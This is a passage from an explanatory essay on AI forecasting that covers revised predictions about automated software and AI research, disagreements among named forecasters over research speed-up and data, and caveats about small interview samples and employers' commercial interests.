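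In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), Greenblatt wrote that he had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be considerably faster. One reason was that AI could do much longer programming tasks than he had expected when the results were easy to check. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were around 20 times as long.

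Another forecaster, who works at METR, had a similar experience. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains why it had become implausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. By February, Opus 4.6 had already solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours.

### Where optimists and doubters disagree

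Hardly any of these people doubt that AI will do most of the coding. They mainly disagree about how much more a laboratory could learn from the same chips. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about this in 2024, and it was still the biggest difference between Erdil and Kokotajlo in 2026. Someone who thinks laboratories waste most of their experiments will expect a much larger speed-up than someone who thinks researchers already choose and run them well.

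Kokotajlo and Tadepalli also disagree about data. Kokotajlo expects AI to stop needing huge numbers of examples fairly quickly once research speeds up, while Tadepalli thinks AI could automate its own development and still lack data about other work.

The superforecasters could accept that AI research will accelerate greatly and still expect the physical world to change slowly. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith questions whether the debate over an explosion is the right one to have. He says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about that possibility.

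### Small samples and employers' interests

The three studies interviewed 31 people in total. Even if Owen had chosen his eight researchers at random, two very optimistic answers would be compatible with anywhere from 3% to 65% of researchers holding that view. These interviews are much better for finding out why people disagree than for estimating how many hold each view.

None of the samples was random. Forethought found its five researchers through its authors' professional networks, and thinks they best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress. METR chose its experts for their experience in AI research or forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. People who find automated AI research implausible are less likely to study it, so they are probably missing from such samples.

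The named forecasters also influence one another. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on his essay, and Patel draws much of his evidence from the same METR, OpenAI and Anthropic reports that other forecasters used. When several of them shorten their timelines in the same month, they may all be reacting to the same news.

Clark and OpenAI have a commercial interest in appearing close to automated research, which is a reason to discount their confidence. But they can also see unreleased models and internal results, so their confidence shouldn't be ignored. Greenblatt, who works outside the companies, made the more cautious forecast for 2026 and was probably further from the truth. Employment doesn't determine people's views, though, since Erdil works at one of the companies with the most to gain from automated research and his forecast is among the slowest.
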